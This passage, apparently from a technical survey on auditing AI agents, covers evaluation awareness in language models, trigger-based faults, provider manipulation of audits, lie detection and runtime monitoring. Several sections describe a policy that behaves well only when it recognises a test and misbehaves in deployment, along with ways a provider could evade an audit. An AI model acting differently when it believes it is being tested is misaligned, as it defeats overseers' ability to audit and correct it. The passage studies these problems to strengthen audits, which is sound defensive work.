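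Findings differ on whether the teacher and student must share a base model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer of three animal preferences between OLMo and Qwen models in either direction. But *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that traits can pass between different models if the queries cover a wide range of topics. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found that, for models without chat training, teacher and student need not share initial weights, training data, size or architecture. A shared base probably makes transfer more reliable without being essential.

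All these studies concern language models and other large neural networks, so they give no reason to expect a decision tree or finite-state machine to learn behaviour missing from its training data. A clone trained from the policy's own base model might. But the French-speaking teachers revealed their trigger on four times as many of the relevant prompts as their students did, so an auditor who can query the original policy should test it directly.

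A clone from the same base could be more useful to an auditor who has only the policy's recorded outputs. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) examines how training changed a student's weights to identify the traits it acquired, without using the training data. An auditor could look for unexpected traits in a clone this way, though a behaviour that depends on a trigger may be harder to recognise than a general preference.

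### Can language models recognise a test?

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 language models can tell tests from real use. They collected 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real conversations and coding sessions, then asked each model up to five questions about each transcript, such as whether its main purpose was to get something done or to assess the model. Each transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test.

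The resulting AUROC, which would be 0.5 for guessing, ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. For each of the three companies, the newest model scored highest, so later models may do better. Needham and colleagues reported values up to 0.83 in 2025, but with different transcripts and questions.

Other studies find the same ability in open models. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) separated test prompts from deployment prompts using the internal activations of all six models it examined, with an AUROC above 0.7. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) ran eight experiments on 37 open models and concluded that recognising tests has several aspects, and that safety claims should specify which one the researchers measured.

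An AUROC of 0.89 implies that, at some cut-off score, the model labels tests as tests at least 53 percentage points more often than it mislabels real transcripts as tests. A policy that behaved well only when the score was above that cut-off could therefore misbehave at least 53 percentage points more often in deployment than in the audit.

Such a policy would also make mistakes, which an auditor could exploit. Suppose the scores for tests and real transcripts follow bell curves of equal width. A policy that recognised 95% of tests would mistake 46% of real transcripts for tests, and would still misbehave in one test out of 20. With 59 independent tests, the auditor would have a 95% chance of seeing it misbehave at least once. But tests from the same benchmark share many features, so a policy that recognises one may recognise them all.

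Li and colleagues asked the models directly, so their results don't show how often a model considers unprompted whether it is being tested, or acts on its conclusion. A model may also hide its ability to recognise tests. Models are poor at judging individual cases, and when six of them assessed real coding sessions, about half of their answers wrongly indicated a test.

Some evidence suggests that recognising a test affects how models behave. Li and colleagues cite experiments in which changing internal signals related to test recognition also changed models' behaviour on safety-related tasks. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) cites a study in which models took fewer covert actions when they reasoned explicitly about being tested, and more when researchers removed that reasoning. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* reports that one outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's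 alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often.

If a policy recognises the queries as a test, even a perfect learner will model only how it behaves in tests.

### Hiding the queries from the provider

When the company rather than the policy adapts to the audit, the auditor can hide which answers matter. The protocol of Godinot and colleagues, published in August 2026, has three steps:

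1. The auditor and the provider agree on a large set C of candidate inputs.
2. The provider runs its model on all of C and commits to the answers, so that it cannot change them later.
3. The auditor retrieves the answers for a secret random sample S from C. A cryptographic method called *private information retrieval* prevents the provider from learning which answers the auditor has read.

The last step is cheap, taking about 0.1 seconds per query for a one-gigabyte table of answers.

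Godinot and colleagues apply the protocol to demographic parity. Let d be the difference between the two groups, and ε the largest difference that the auditor allows. A provider that knows S must change at least (d − ε)n answers to pass, where n is the size of the smaller group in S. If each group in S has 200 people and d exceeds ε by 0.01, the provider can pass by changing two answers. If it doesn't know S, it has to change answers throughout C.

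To catch the changes, the auditor includes some inputs for which it already knows the deployed model's answer, for example from the public version of the service. A single mismatch reveals the manipulation. Godinot and colleagues calculated the chance of a mismatch for classifiers trained on three datasets, assuming that C is twice as large as S and the provider wants to hide half of the difference between the groups. The table gives three of their seven cases, with 50 known answers.

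| Data and groups | Changes, S known | Changes, S hidden | Detection, S known | Detection, S hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal defendants, by race | 39 | 156 | 68% | 90% |
| Credit card clients, by gender | 38 | 152 | 20% | 36% |
| Social media posts, by language | 7 | 26 | 1.5% | 2.8% |

Hiding S often nearly doubles the chance of detection, but this result depends on how cautious the provider is. Detection depends on the share of answers changed, not the number. A provider that reduced the difference in C exactly to ε would change the same share as in an ordinary audit, and would pass about half the time. Godinot and colleagues assume that the provider wants to pass at least 80% of the time, so their formula adds a safety margin. In all seven cases the margin is larger than ε, so they have the provider remove the whole difference instead of half, which doubles the share of changed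 answers. A smaller margin would probably be enough in practice, and would make the provider harder to catch than the table indicates.

The protocol offers little protection against rare faults. The provider needs to change only one answer to hide a single forbidden payment, however large C is, and the auditor's known answers are unlikely to include it. The protocol also doesn't hide that an audit is taking place. If every input in C looks like a test, a policy that recognises tests can behave well on all of them.

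The auditor could still use L* with this protocol, retrieving each answer privately as the learner needs it. But the provider would have to answer every sequence that L* might query. This is feasible for the refund agent, whose three inputs form 88,572 sequences of up to ten steps, but it would be impossible for an agent that takes free text.

### Detecting dishonest answers

An auditor may have no independent source of correct answers. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute*, published in November 2026, Goyal, Cen and Ho tested whether the auditor can still detect dishonest answers. They trained 1,500 small classifiers and simulated a developer who sometimes reports the model's response to a different input. They chose an input for which the model made the opposite decision with similar confidence. They then tested whether a neural network could distinguish honest responses from dishonest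 ones on classifiers it had not seen.

When the detector had only the yes-or-no decision, its AUROC stayed at about 0.50, no better than guessing, however much data or computing power it had. Adding the model's confidence score raised the average AUROC by 0.08. Adding the hidden layer closest to the output raised it by another 0.06, the middle layer by almost nothing, and the layer closest to the input by 0.05, bringing it to about 0.69.

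Internal access helps because activations near the input still contain information about which input the model received, whereas a yes-or-no decision contains almost no such information because countless inputs could produce the same answer. The experiment assumes that the developer passes on genuine activations from the other input. A developer who invented activations to fit the query might escape detection, though Goyal and colleagues expect that activations would be hard to fake across many layers.

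They also trained detectors to recognise lies by four large language models. With full internal access and the most training data, the detectors averaged an AUROC of 0.99 on the kind of lie they were trained on, in which the model had been instructed to deceive. They averaged only 0.67 on other kinds, such as denying knowledge of a harmful subject, and more training data often made performance on these slightly worse. An auditor rarely knows in advance what kind of lie to expect, so the lower figure is the more realistic estimate of performance in an audit.

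### Queries from deployment logs

If a policy can recognise artificial tests, the auditor can use real conversations instead. Li and colleagues describe a method that OpenAI researchers proposed in 2025. The auditor takes a recorded conversation, removes the last reply and has the model under test write a new one. The prompt is therefore exactly what a real user and system produced.

The earlier replies may still reveal the test if another model wrote them. Li and colleagues found that the identity of that model explained about 11% of the variation in test scores for real transcripts, and that every model they queried rated conversations with Claude models as more realistic. Replacing up to nine of the last messages did not remove the effect. They recommend using conversations with models from the same family as the model being tested.

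An auditor of a deployed agent can also draw queries from the agent's own logs. The audit distribution then matches past deployment, so the sampling bounds apply to the inputs the agent receives in use. This assumes that the logs are complete and genuine, and that users will continue to behave as they did. A new model has no logs, and those from an older model can only approximate the inputs the new one will receive.

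The method also tests only one reply per conversation. If that reply calls a tool or asks the user a question, someone has to simulate the tool's output or the user's answer to continue, and the simulation may contain signs of a test. As with any recorded traces, the logs may never include a planted trigger.

### Comparing the deployed policy with the surrogate

An auditor can avoid staged tests by monitoring the policy while it works. Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026), in *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, do this with rules written in temporal logic. At each step, a language model identifies which relevant events have occurred, such as "user verified" or "refund paid". An algorithm then rewrites each rule as the condition that must still hold. For example, the rule "no payment until the user is verified" stays the same after a refused request, becomes true after an identity check, and becomes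 false if a payment comes before the check.

If the event labels are correct, every violation the monitor reports is real. In three simulated environments, small language models that only labelled events for the monitor did at least as well as frontier models that judged whole transcripts. A version of the monitor that predicts violations and intervenes also reduced violations.

The monitor can use a surrogate in place of the written rule. It gives the surrogate the same observations as the deployed policy and compares their actions at each step. This tests premise 2 (that the surrogate and policy agree) on the inputs the policy receives in deployment, so the auditor doesn't have to guess a trigger. The two-state surrogate would refuse an unverified user's tenth request, which the faulty refund agent pays, so the monitor would raise an alarm the first time the fault occurred.

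The monitor can also block the payment. If it allows only actions that the surrogate permits, and the surrogate permits no violation, the monitored system satisfies the property whatever the policy does. This guarantee holds only if the monitor interprets observations and actions correctly, and it doesn't cover the policy running without the monitor. If the surrogate permits only one action in each state, it has in effect replaced the policy.

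An inaccurate surrogate makes a poor monitor. One with 98% fidelity would raise about four alarms in a run of 200 steps, and most of those alarms might be harmless. A more permissive surrogate raises fewer alarms but misses more problems. For example, the machine built from a telecom agent's traces would overlook many skipped checks.

Even an imperfect surrogate can reveal that a policy behaves differently after the audit. Suppose its output differs from the policy's on 2% of steps in the audit and 3% in deployment. About 3,800 independent steps from each would give the auditor an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. The increase could have any of the three causes, or it could occur because users behave differently from the auditor.

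Replaying the new disagreements in a sandbox can help separate these explanations. If a deterministic policy repeats the action, the input is enough to cause it, which points to a missing context or a planted trigger. The auditor can then vary the input to find which part matters. If the policy acts differently in the sandbox, the auditor should check whether the provider has changed the model and whether the replay left out part of the agent's memory. If neither explains the difference, the policy is probably responding to something about the sandbox.
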